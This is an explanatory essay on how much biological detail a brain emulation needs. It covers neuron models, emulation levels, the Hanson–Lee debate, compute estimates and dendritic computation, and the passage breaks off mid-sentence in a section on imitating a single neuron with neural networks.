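# How much biological detail a brain emulation needs: glia, neuromodulators, firing thresholds and the body

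## Brain emulation and the levels at which a brain can be modelled

A brain emulation is a computer model that copies the causal workings of a brain at a chosen level of detail. To build one, researchers would record the activity of a living brain, map its structure after death, and use both sets of data to determine the model's equations. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field seventeen years later.

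Nobody has emulated a human brain. Scientists have built basic models of all or nearly all the neurons in a roundworm (about 300) and a fruit fly (about 140,000). A human brain has about 86 billion, and a team at Fudan University in China has run a network of that size, made of very simple neurons, on about 14,000 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain. Schons explains in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the team had to guess the wiring from brain scans too coarse to show single cells, and used several times fewer synapses per neuron than a real brain. Matching the number of neurons is therefore not enough. A brain also contains glia (its non-neuronal cells) and hundreds of signalling chemicals, and it sits in a body that feeds it and sends it signals. Anyone emulating a brain has to decide which of these to include and how closely to copy them.

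### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and can send out a signal in response. Branches called dendrites collect the inputs, and a long fibre called the axon carries the output. The voltage across the cell's membrane is typically around −70 millivolts at rest. Ion channels, which are proteins that let charged atoms through the membrane, raise or lower this voltage as they open and close. If the voltage rises past a value called the firing threshold, so many channels open that the neuron produces a spike, a sharp electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond.

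The spike travels along the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. There it triggers the release of a neurotransmitter, a chemical that moves the receiving cell's voltage towards or away from its threshold. A mammalian neuron makes between 8,000 and 30,000 synapses. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and by how many synapses.

All the spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so their shape can carry no information. Wulfram Gerstner and colleagues use this fact in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of their textbook, to justify models that leave out the shape of each spike and record only its timing.

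### Emulation and simulation

In computer science, an emulator lets one machine run programs written for another by imitating the other machine's inner operations. Sandberg and Bostrom use the word in much the same sense for brains. In their usage, an emulation reproduces a brain's outputs by carrying out the same internal causal steps, whereas a simulation only has to reproduce the outputs.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model can learn to write in the diarist's style and express their views, and it may be very convincing on familiar subjects. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the language model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory from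 the copied trace or report that there is none.

Sandberg and Bostrom also define simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a brain has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and a second function turns the state into output. A model simulates the brain if it gives the same output, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same input. It emulates the brain only if its state also changes by the rule f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Taken literally, this definition is too strict for any model, because even three neurons can produce chaotic behaviour, in which tiny initial differences grow until the two systems diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test: the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the model does is something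 the brain might have done.

The definition leaves open the level at which the steps have to match. Someone who emulates an old computer copies the processor and memory but ignores the currents in the circuits, because only the stored bits matter to the programs. There is no comparable specification of which details matter in a brain. A network of crude neurons wired according to a real connectome may count as an emulation at the level of crude neurons, but calling it an emulation does not establish that this level is good enough.

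### The ladder of neuron models

The most detailed models use molecular dynamics, which simulates individual atoms, for example as they pass through an ion channel. These simulations usually cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, but much of what channels do takes milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect molecular dynamics to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

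The next level of detail is to model a neuron's electrical currents. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the spike of the squid giant axon with separate sodium, potassium and leak currents. Their equations track the membrane voltage and "gating variables", which express how far each kind of channel is open. Calculating a single spike then took eight hours on a hand-cranked machine. A computer needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand arithmetic operations to simulate each millisecond of a neuron's activity.

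A multi-compartment model divides the neuron into connected segments and can give each its own Hodgkin-Huxley currents, so activity can differ between branches. Some models use thousands of compartments, but two to five may be enough in many situations to capture the main interactions between the dendrites and the cell body. The computation required rises roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that one compartment per synapse would mean 10<sup>15</sup> compartments for a human brain.

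Point neurons leave out the cell's spatial shape and sum all inputs in one place. They can still model the currents in detail, as a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron does. Eugene Izhikevich devised a point neuron that needs less computation. It has just two variables, one for voltage and one for recovery, but can still produce bursts and other complicated firing patterns. In a 2004 comparison, Izhikevich reported that this model could reproduce 21 features of real spiking at 13 operations per millisecond, against 19 features at 1,200 operations for Hodgkin-Huxley and 3 features at 5 operations for a basic integrate-and-fire neuron. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the simpler models. It left out dendrites and synapses, and later work found that the Izhikevich model can need hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when high accuracy matters.

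Firing-rate units represent a neuron, or a group of neurons, by its average activity rather than by individual spikes. Most artificial neural networks use units of this general kind. These units leave out the timing of each spike, which can matter for learning. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision finer than five milliseconds.

### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

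The simplest spiking model in wide use is the leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly rely on it. It treats the membrane as a capacitor, which stores charge, beside a resistor, through which charge leaks away. An input current I divides between the two. If V is the voltage measured from rest, R the resistance and C the capacitance, then V/R leaks out and C dV/dt charges the membrane, which gives I = V/R + C dV/dt. Multiplying by R, and writing τ (tau) for the product RC, yields the usual form:

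τ dV/dt = −V + RI

The term −V pulls the voltage back towards rest, RI pushes it up, and τ sets how fast it responds. The equation does not produce spikes by itself, so the modeller adds a rule that when V reaches the threshold θ, the neuron fires and V returns to zero.

Under a constant current the voltage follows V(t) = RI(1 − e<sup>−t/τ</sup>), a curve that climbs steeply at first and flattens out as it nears RI. Setting V equal to θ and solving for the time gives the interval between spikes, a result that Heeger (2000), in *Integrate and Fire Model of Spike Generation*, derives in the same way:

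T = −τ ln(1 − θ/RI)

If τ is 20 milliseconds, RI is 20 millivolts and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest, then T = −20 ln(1 − 15/20) = 20 ln 4, or 27.7 milliseconds, and the neuron fires about 36 times a second. With RI at 14 millivolts it never fires, because the voltage levels off 1 millivolt below the threshold. Doubling RI from 20 to 40 millivolts shortens the interval to 9.4 milliseconds and roughly triples the rate, to 106 spikes a second. Real neurons also need a short pause after each spike. If that pause lasts 4 milliseconds, a value Heeger uses, the original rate falls from 36 to between 31 and 32 spikes a second.

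Heeger notes that the model's curve relating current to firing rate closely resembles that of cortical cells. Under constant input, however, the model fires at regular intervals, whereas neurons in a living cortex fire very irregularly. Adding noise to the input only partly corrects this. The model's past firing also has no effect on its later behaviour, because V is the only quantity that changes and each spike resets it to the same value. In many real neurons past firing does have an effect, for instance through an adaptive threshold that rises with each spike and then slowly falls.

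### Levels of emulation and scale separation

A whole brain can be modelled in more ways than a single neuron can. Sandberg and Bostrom arranged the options in eleven levels, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala proposed at the Oxford workshop.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information processing in the abstract |
| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Whole regions, each with a function, and their links |
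| 3 | Analogue network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages, usually in compartments |
| 6 | Metabolome | Also the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Also protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Also how proteins have joined together |
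| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Also where they lie inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A modeller can stop partway down this table if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that one can predict its behaviour at some level without knowing what happens at the levels below. Laser light comes from many atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, yet physicists can calculate its growth and decay from a few large-scale quantities. Similarly, one can predict the logic of a digital computer without tracking individual electrons. Turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies keep altering large ones, so a prediction has to include them all.

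Sandberg and Bostrom list scale separation in the brain as an assumption, meaning that the brain can be modelled at some level without tracking the finer detail below it. They think the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their concentrations. If no cut-off exists at any workable level, emulation fails, because processes the model leaves out would keep affecting the ones it includes. They mention an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions. This is evidence against replacing groups of neurons with averages, but it is weak evidence on whether a model needs detail below the level of the neuron.

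An informal poll at the workshop put the necessary detail at levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first. The poll is weak evidence because the report's acknowledgements name only thirteen participants, and the organisers had invited them to discuss how emulation might be done. One of them, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, later said in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that the report did not amount to a roadmap, because it concentrated on scanning structure and neglected the problem of working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. Koene guessed, as "strictly a hunch", that an emulation would work mostly at one level and use deeper levels in certain places.

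Sandberg and Bostrom also estimated how likely an emulation was to need particular components. They rated synaptic adaptation (short-lived changes in a synapse after repeated use) and undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely to be needed. (A neuromodulator is a signalling chemical, such as dopamine, that changes how neurons and synapses respond, often over a wide area.) They rated the body's chemical environment as somewhat likely and glia as possible. Koene agreed with all of these ratings, which were informal judgements not based directly on experiments.

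### The scales of the 2025 report

Zanichelli and colleagues replaced the single ladder with several scales of up to four grades each, so that a model can be rated as detailed in one respect and crude in another. The right-hand column below gives the minimum for calling a model an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), states this minimum in words.

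| Scale | Lowest grade | Grades between | Highest grade | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Random or artificial | Statistical rules, simple or complex | Complete connectome with verified synapses | Accurate connectome at synaptic level |
| Cell types | One type | Excitatory and inhibitory; then subclasses | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Diversity of cell types |
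| Plasticity (change with use) | None | Short-term; then more extensive rules, such as those based on spike timing | Full, with connections growing and disappearing | Not listed |
| Neuron model | No entry | Firing-rate units; then point neurons | Compartments | At least point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator; then several | Interacting systems with feedback | Not listed |
| Temporal resolution | None, or "before" and "after" | Hundreds of milliseconds or slower; then the scale of spikes | Microseconds or faster | The scale of spikes |

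The model must also cover approximately all the neurons. The full report sets the minimum at 90 per cent of them, and the web summary sets it at 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume.

Because of the two gaps in the right-hand column, a model with frozen synapses and no dopamine could meet the minimum, although it could not form a lasting memory. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that an emulation without synaptic change would probably be a severely confused mind with permanent amnesia for anything new. Zanichelli and colleagues do not deny this. They use their minimum to identify candidates for emulation, and treat faithfulness, meaning how closely a model's predictions match the real brain, as a separate measurement.

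Even people who worked on the same report set different requirements for a brain emulation. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, a companion for general readers, Schons requires a "biologically faithful" emulation to have multi-compartment neurons, full plasticity, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. No model built so far meets these requirements. Schons calls them a working definition and adds that no official one exists.

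The lists record what informed people consider reasonable, but Zanichelli and colleagues say nobody yet knows what level of biological detail a faithful emulation requires. They note that this affects hardware planning, because the 2008 estimates for running a human brain ranged from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations per second, depending on the level chosen. Their two reference cases, one with LIF neurons and one with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, leave out neuromodulation, glia and long-term learning. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 Launched*, the announcement of the report on the forum LessWrong, sets finding out which biological features are necessary as one of two challenges for the next phase of research. It proposes measuring as much as possible in worms, fish larvae and flies and seeing which features the models need. That should settle a good deal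 about small brains, but Schons describes any generalisation to human brains as speculative.

### What a component does, and what counts as a mind

Asking whether an emulation "needs" glia or dopamine runs several questions together. One set concerns the part that a component plays.

A component has a support role if it keeps neurons alive and working and does nothing else that matters to the model. For example, real neurons die without a supply of oxygen, but simulated neurons don't need one, so the modeller can leave it out. Other components affect the signals in a constant way, and a model can represent that effect as a fixed parameter. The fatty sheath around an axon speeds up its spikes, and as long as the sheath does not change, the model can use a single number for the delay along that axon. A state variable, such as the voltage of an LIF neuron, is a quantity that the model has to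 update as it runs because its changes affect what happens next.

A support role adds no work for the modeller, and a fixed parameter needs one good measurement. A state variable needs a starting value, computing power and a correct rule for how it changes. The rule is often the hardest of these to obtain.

A component that can be held fixed in a short run may have to vary in a longer one. Synaptic strengths can stay fixed in a model of a one-second reflex, but they must vary in a model that is supposed to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar point about the birth of new neurons in adult brains, which takes more than a week, so an emulation meant to run faithfully for only a few days could probably ignore it.

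An emulation's "capacity for mind" may mean its ability to perceive, remember, reason and act as well as a brain does, its preservation of a particular person's memories and character, or its consciousness. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria separate these. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, an "individual" emulation resembles one particular brain more than any other, and a "mind emulation" has subjective experience. They then set aside consciousness and the philosophical question of whether an emulation would be the same person. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise leave out consciousness and the preservation of personality. When either group calls a component necessary, they therefore usually mean that it is needed to reproduce behaviour or neural activity, and the judgement may not hold for preserving a person or producing consciousness.

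The detail needed to reproduce a brain's abilities can differ from the detail needed to preserve the person. The spinal cord contains learned control of movement, so an emulation attached to a generic cord might perform badly at first, practically paralysed for months while it adapted. Sandberg and Bostrom infer that the person would still survive the substitution, because people with spinal injuries remain the same people. In other cases, preserving the person can require more detail. Average strengths for certain synapses might be enough for an emulation to reason well, but to remember a particular person's childhood it would need the strengths from that person's own brain.

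## Whether an evolved brain can be simplified at all

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the brain's details stop mattering below some level. In 2011 the economist Robin Hanson, who had taken part in their Oxford workshop, gave a reason to expect this of an evolved organ. He was replying to Timothy B. Lee, a technology writer who saw no reason to think anyone would ever copy a brain in software.

Lee argued in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain* that engineers can emulate an old computer because its specification lists the details that matter. The brain has no specification because nobody designed it, so a modeller has to guess which details to leave out, and some guesses will be wrong.

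### Hanson's argument from selection

*Signal Mappers Decouple*, Hanson's reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, starts by defining a signal processor as a device that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. A telephone, for example, should turn the same voice into the same signal on a hot day and on a cold one. But a telephone has vastly more physical variables than the few that carry the signal. If the others had much effect on the signal, the output would change with the temperature. A working signal processor therefore has to keep its signals largely independent of its other physical variables, which Hanson calls decoupling.

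Evolution selected brains over millions of years for turning sensory signals into useful behaviour, so Hanson expects brains to be decoupled too. The weather wasn't selected to process signals, so a weather model can't ignore small details in the same way. On this view, emulating a brain requires only its signal variables and the rule by which each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones.

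The claim is easier to assess in the notation used earlier, where a brain's state x changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Split x into the signal variables s and everything else, z. In general the next value of s depends on both:

s(t+1) = g(I, s(t), z(t))

Decoupling means that changes in z within its normal range make hardly any difference to s(t+1), so a model can replace z with a constant. We cannot infer from this what would happen if z took a value that no living brain has ever had.

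Hanson allows one exception, for signal processors that use random noise. They get it by coupling part of the system to physical variables unrelated to the signal. This is only a small problem for a modeller, since almost any source of noise will do. Sandberg and Bostrom likewise expected an ordinary random number generator to be good enough, unless the brain's noise contains a hidden pattern that matters.

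As evidence, Hanson pointed to the 200,000 people who then had cochlear implants, devices that turn sound into electrical stimulation of the auditory nerve. The implants perform most of the ear's practical functions without modelling its physics in detail. He also noted that people still function reasonably well after a blow to the head, or on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters.

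Lee thought the implants were a poor example. Engineers had known how to turn sound into electricity for more than a century, so they could build a substitute ear using only a description of what the ear does. Nobody has such a description for most of the brain.

The evidence from drugs is also weaker than it looks. Someone who has taken a drug that alters dopamine signalling still has a dopamine system that can partly compensate, whereas a model without dopamine lacks that system entirely. Some drugs also have drastic effects at ordinary doses. A general anaesthetic, for example, stops purposeful behaviour. The brain's tolerance of moderate changes in its chemistry therefore doesn't justify leaving that chemistry out of a model.

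Hanson's main claim, however, was only that emulations could replace human workers in most of the economy, and for that the equivalent of "human brains on mild drugs" would be good enough. Such an emulation might do a job well without preserving a particular person's memories or character.

### Small errors and large systems

Lee's second objection was that small errors in the model neurons would grow over time. Weather forecasts go wrong after a week or two for the same reason, as tiny errors in the starting conditions keep growing.

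Growing errors of this kind need not ruin an emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom's weaker test only requires it to do something the brain might have done. A weather model that has diverged from the real weather still produces plausible weather, with storms and sunny days in about the right proportions. Similarly, an emulation could be good even if it chose porridge on a morning when the original would have chosen cornflakes.

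Errors that all go in the same direction are more worrying because they don't average out. If every model synapse were slightly too strong, the network might settle into something like a seizure. Similarly, a climate model with a wrong constant can end up with the wrong climate even if its starting conditions are accurate. Leaving out a component that steadies the brain's activity could cause this kind of error. Lee's objection therefore has some force against leaving out regulatory processes, but much less against ignoring random molecular detail.

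### Protein folding as a test case

Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* added a third objection, that knowing all of a system's parts and rules may not be enough to calculate what the whole system will do. Lee's example was protein folding, in which a chain of amino acids folds into a particular shape. Biologists knew a great deal about the chain and the forces acting on it, but computer scientists class the general folding problem as NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the chains get longer. Lee thought even the most powerful computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein "within our lifetimes".

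A reader called Peter replied that NP-hardness describes the hardest cases, and that typical cases can be much easier. Lee agreed that this was an important caveat, but still thought protein folding was a useful example because folding even a few hundred amino acids took an enormous amount of computing power. Hanson answered that protein folding, like the weather, was not designed to process signals, so nobody should expect it to have the decoupling that makes a brain simpler.

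Less than ten years later, a computer program could do most of what Lee had thought unlikely. In a blind international test in 2020, DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of most of the proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. It worked from what it had learned in training on more than 100,000 known structures, and from clues in related proteins from other species, without simulating how the atoms move.

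This removes Lee's example but only part of the argument. AlphaFold 2 shows that a problem can have a practical solution even if its worst cases are intractable and simulating it from the physics takes a great deal of computation. Evolution has also favoured proteins that fold reliably, while most random chains have no stable shape, so selection probably made the shapes of natural proteins easier to predict than those of chains in general. That supports Hanson's side, although Hanson had not claimed it.

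However, AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, not how the protein folds into it, so in the terms used for brains it is a simulation rather than an emulation. It also needed a huge collection of known protein structures to learn from, and nobody has thousands of scanned brains with records of how their owners behaved. Researchers can record from many neurons of the same type, though, so machine learning may work better for models of single cells than for whole brains.

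### An evolved circuit that used its chip's physics

Hanson's argument implies that selection will produce devices whose signals don't depend on irrelevant physics. Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had already run a relevant experiment, described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996).

Thompson used a chip made of simple logic cells that software can connect in different ways. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone, using only 100 cells and no clock to keep them in step. Thompson began with 50 random configurations, tested each on the real chip, and bred the next generation from the best, with some random mutations. Within about 5,000 generations, the circuit could do the task.

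To find out which cells the circuit used, Thompson held cells at a constant value and checked whether performance dropped. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output. They presumably acted through the chip's power supply or electromagnetic effects, which a logic diagram leaves out. The circuit worked over a range of only about 10°C and did somewhat worse when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

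So selection can produce a device that relies on physical side effects, and a copy of only this circuit's logic would have failed. A more detailed model that included voltages and the power supply might still have worked. The experiment counts against one simplification but does not rule out others.

Thompson's later experiments help to explain the result. When he tested the candidates on several chips, at different temperatures and supply voltages, evolution found circuits that worked across all these conditions. In the first experiment he had used a single chip at roughly room temperature, so depending on that chip's quirks did not lower a circuit's fitness. Selection acts against a device's dependence on a condition only when that condition varies while the device is evolving.

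Brains evolved with some conditions that varied and others that stayed nearly constant. Every brain grows from slightly different genes, and its molecules constantly move around and get replaced. A brain that needed each molecule in an exact place would not work for long. In crabs, neurons with quite different properties can produce the same rhythm. But every human brain has had astrocytes (a type of glial cell), dopamine, a blood supply and a temperature close to 37°C. Hanson's argument doesn't rule out that brains depend on these. It gives a good reason to ignore the position of each molecule, but a much weaker one to leave out a whole type of cell.

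### Whether anyone can find the simple description

Even if Hanson is right that a simple description of the brain exists, people may not be able to find it. Lee noticed a shift in Hanson's position. In the interview that started the exchange, Hanson had seemed to say that people could scan and copy a brain without understanding it, but picking out the "signal dimensions" requires a good deal of understanding.

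Hanson replied that one only needs to understand each type of cell, and developed the point in a later post on Overcoming Bias, *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* A model can leave out the complicated machinery a cell uses to reproduce and defend itself. It needs to include only the cell's work for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. Hanson thought this work was probably simple for most cells, because it looks simple in the parts that researchers have modeled, such as the first stages of sight and hearing.

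Those may be unusually easy cases. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, warns that if the remaining circuits are unexplained because simple models fail on them, the successes are weak evidence about those circuits. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gave Carlsmith a different explanation, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*. Researchers can control what reaches the eye and measure what leaves it, which is much harder for a circuit deep in the brain. Both explanations are plausible, and the successes can't show which is right.

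A study of a computer chip shows that a simple description can be hard to find even when one certainly exists. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) used neuroscientists' methods to study a simulated 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, in which they could observe and alter every transistor. They found, for example, that removing certain transistors stopped the chip from running the game *Donkey Kong* but not other games. A neuroscientist might have concluded that these were the transistors for *Donkey Kong*, but they carried out some basic operation that the game happened to need. Carlsmith reports that the methods revealed structure in the data but not how the chip processes information.

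Scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 nobody had a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. The map doesn't give the connection strengths and other parameters that a model needs, and these are very hard to measure. Marblestone therefore did not take the lack of such a simulation as a sign that the worm's neurons do anything exotic.

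Failures like these therefore do little to show that a brain has no simple description, but they are good evidence that finding one will take more than a wiring diagram.

### How much computation the other signals would add

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to forecast progress in AI, Carlsmith estimated how much computing power would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. The estimates are rough, and Carlsmith says they should be "held lightly".

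The main calculation starts with 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which makes 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> arrivals a second in total. It allows 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each arrival, to cover the spike's effect and some learning, which gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. Computing when each neuron fires adds a number of operations in the same range. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second would be enough, and put the chance of needing more than 10<sup>21</sup> below 10 per cent.

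Carlsmith guessed that the brain's other signals would not raise these figures much, because most of them are slower than spikes, less precisely aimed or less common. Neuropeptides, for instance, are signalling molecules that drift through the space between cells and act on whole groups of neurons. By one estimate, a nerve ending needs about 400 spikes to release a single packet of them.

For glia, the argument rests partly on cell counts. The brain has about one glial cell for every neuron, according to better counts than those behind the ten to one ratio that textbooks used to give. If modelling a glial cell took as much computation as modelling a neuron, including all the glia would roughly double the total at most, a small increase compared with a range that spans a factor of 10,000. Glia also use far less energy than neurons. According to one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about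 3 per cent as much as a neuron, which would be surprising if glia did most of the brain's information processing.

Electrical synapses, which let current flow directly between cells, are harder to dismiss. A model needs to update an ordinary synapse only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, but it may need to update an electrical synapse every millisecond. Each electrical synapse would then take about 1,000 times as much computation, so electrical synapses would have to be about 1,000 times rarer to avoid dominating the total. Carlsmith set this worry aside mainly because neuroscientists tend to treat electrical synapses as minor.

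Much of the case rests on that kind of deference, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the prevailing view might reflect old assumptions or the limits of experimental tools. Marblestone broadly agreed with the conclusion but thought it could be wrong because there are so many neuropeptides that their interactions might take a lot of computing, even if each one acts slowly.

A model may still need to include these signals. Carlsmith says explicitly that he was asking whether they would add much computation, not whether they matter. A single number for the level of dopamine in some region, updated ten times a second, would take almost no computation, but it might affect learning at millions of synapses. Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar distinction in 2008. They thought undiscovered neuromodulators were very likely to be needed, but rated adding them as only a minor problem for implementation.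 However, they called it a sizeable challenge to work out quantitative models of how all the neuromodulators act.

Carlsmith's figures are also for matching what a brain can do by any method, given the right software. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's own steps, so it could need considerably more computing power.

### What neuroscientists expect

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, and they disagreed. Several expected quite simple neuron models to be enough, while others were agnostic or leaned towards much higher estimates. They also drew different conclusions from evolution. Marblestone expected evolution to reuse simple, reliable parts, since a developing brain has to work "without every molecule mattering". Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist, thought evolution works by adding complexity. Many of the experts admitted that views on the question, sometimes including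 their own, are partly based on gut feeling, training, or the hope that their own research will prove tractable.

In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, participants generally favoured models somewhere between spiking networks and the chemistry of metabolites. Their reasons varied with the goal. John Fiala thought that spiking networks were the minimum needed to capture what is specific to an individual brain, but that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably require the chemical level or something deeper. Two participants thought that the first emulations might need still finer detail, but they expected most of the work to move to simpler levels once researchers understood the basics. Their view implies that a simple description exists but that researchers must build a complicated model to find it.

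Nobody had surveyed neuroscientists about emulation when Hanson wrote the post on brain cells. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, Emil Kendziorra and Andrew McKenzie (2025) later did so in *What are memories made of?*, a survey mainly about how the brain stores long-term memories. They received 312 responses between August and October 2024, 33 from specialists in engrams (the physical traces of memories) and 279 from people listed in the abstracts of a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. The response rates were only 12.1 and 7.3 per cent, and about a quarter of those who started did not finish, so the results may not represent neuroscientists as a whole.

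In the survey, 70.5 per cent of respondents agreed that the structural basis of long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Most also said that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require measuring at least some individual biomolecules, and the only details a majority ruled out were those at the scale of atoms and below. The two answers are compatible if, for example, the strength of a synapse depends on how many receptor molecules it has. A fairly simple model could then store the strength as one number, although someone would have to count molecules to obtain it.

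Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked respondents how likely it was that a perfectly preserved brain would hold enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 per cent, but answers clustered around 10 per cent and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among engram specialists and 50 per cent in the conference group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

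The median estimate for an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40 per cent if researchers had a detailed map of its brain but only recordings from other members of its species. It rose to 62 per cent if they could also record from that animal's own cells before preserving the brain. Many respondents evidently thought that a structural map would miss something about how an individual's cells behave, and that recordings could supply it.

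The survey is weaker evidence about glia and neuromodulators than it might seem. It was about where the brain stores memories, and a brain could store them in its synapses but still need other components to form or use them. Some respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, and at least one called where memories are stored a matter of "wild speculation".

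## What is lost when a neuron is reduced to a single point

Point neurons, such as the LIF neuron, add up all their inputs in one place, which real neurons do not do. A pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex, receives thousands of inputs across a tree of dendrites, and the effect of each input depends on which branch it reaches and what else is happening on that branch. Whether an emulation can ignore this depends on how much of the cell's computation happens in the dendrites and whether the rest of the network relies on it.

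### What dendrites do with their inputs

In the 1950s and 1960s the biophysicist Wilfrid Rall showed that dendrites behave like leaky electrical cables. After a brief input, the voltage of an LIF neuron decays along a single exponential curve. In a dendritic tree the voltage follows a sum of such curves, which Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, write as

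V(t) = c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−t/τ<sub>0</sub></sup> + c<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−t/τ<sub>1</sub></sup> + c<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−t/τ<sub>2</sub></sup> + …

Here τ<sub>0</sub> is the membrane time constant, as in an LIF neuron. The other time constants are shorter and describe how fast the voltage evens out between different parts of the tree. The coefficients vary with location, so an input near the tip of a dendrite has a smaller, later and more drawn-out effect on the cell body than one close by. If inputs simply added up, a modeller could account for distance in a point neuron by giving each far-off synapse a fixed, weaker and slower effect.

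NMDA receptors, channels at excitatory synapses that respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, are the main reason that inputs don't simply add up. Magnesium ions block these channels at rest and leave only when the voltage nearby has risen. If enough neighbouring synapses are active within a few tens of milliseconds, the voltage rises, more NMDA receptors start to pass current, and that current raises the voltage further. This produces an NMDA spike, a voltage surge that lasts tens of milliseconds in one stretch of dendrite. The same number of inputs scattered over the whole dendritic tree may not produce one.

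Suppose inputs A and B lie on one branch of a neuron and C and D on another, and the cell fires only when both inputs on at least one branch are active. No choice of synaptic strengths lets a point neuron do the same. If its threshold is θ, the strengths of A and B must add up to at least θ, and so must those of C and D, which makes at least 2θ for all four. But the neuron must stay silent when only A and C are active, and when only B and D are. Each of those pairs must therefore add up to less than θ, which makes less than 2θ for the same four strengths and contradicts the first total. Three point neurons could do it, with one for each branch and a third that fires if either of the others does.

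The order of the inputs matters too. *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020) examined a model of a mouse neuron with nine synapses along one branch. Earlier work on this model had shown that the cell body responds more strongly when the synapses fire in sequence from the tip of the branch inwards than in the reverse order. Synapses on a point neuron have no positions, so it responds the same way to both sequences unless the modeller gives each synapse its own delay.

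Shapira and colleagues describe human neurons in which either of two input pathways alone can set off a calcium spike in the main dendrite, but both together can't. Logicians call this operation exclusive-or (XOR), and a single point neuron that only adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold can't perform it.

### How large a network it takes to imitate one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues measured the combined effect of these details by training artificial neural networks to imitate a single cell. The cell was a computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from rat cortex, with 12 kinds of ion channel in each compartment of its dendrites. They delivered random excitatory and inhibitory spikes across its whole dendritic tree. The artificial network received the same spikes and had to predict, millisecond by millisecond, whether the cell would fire and what the voltage in its cell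 body would be.

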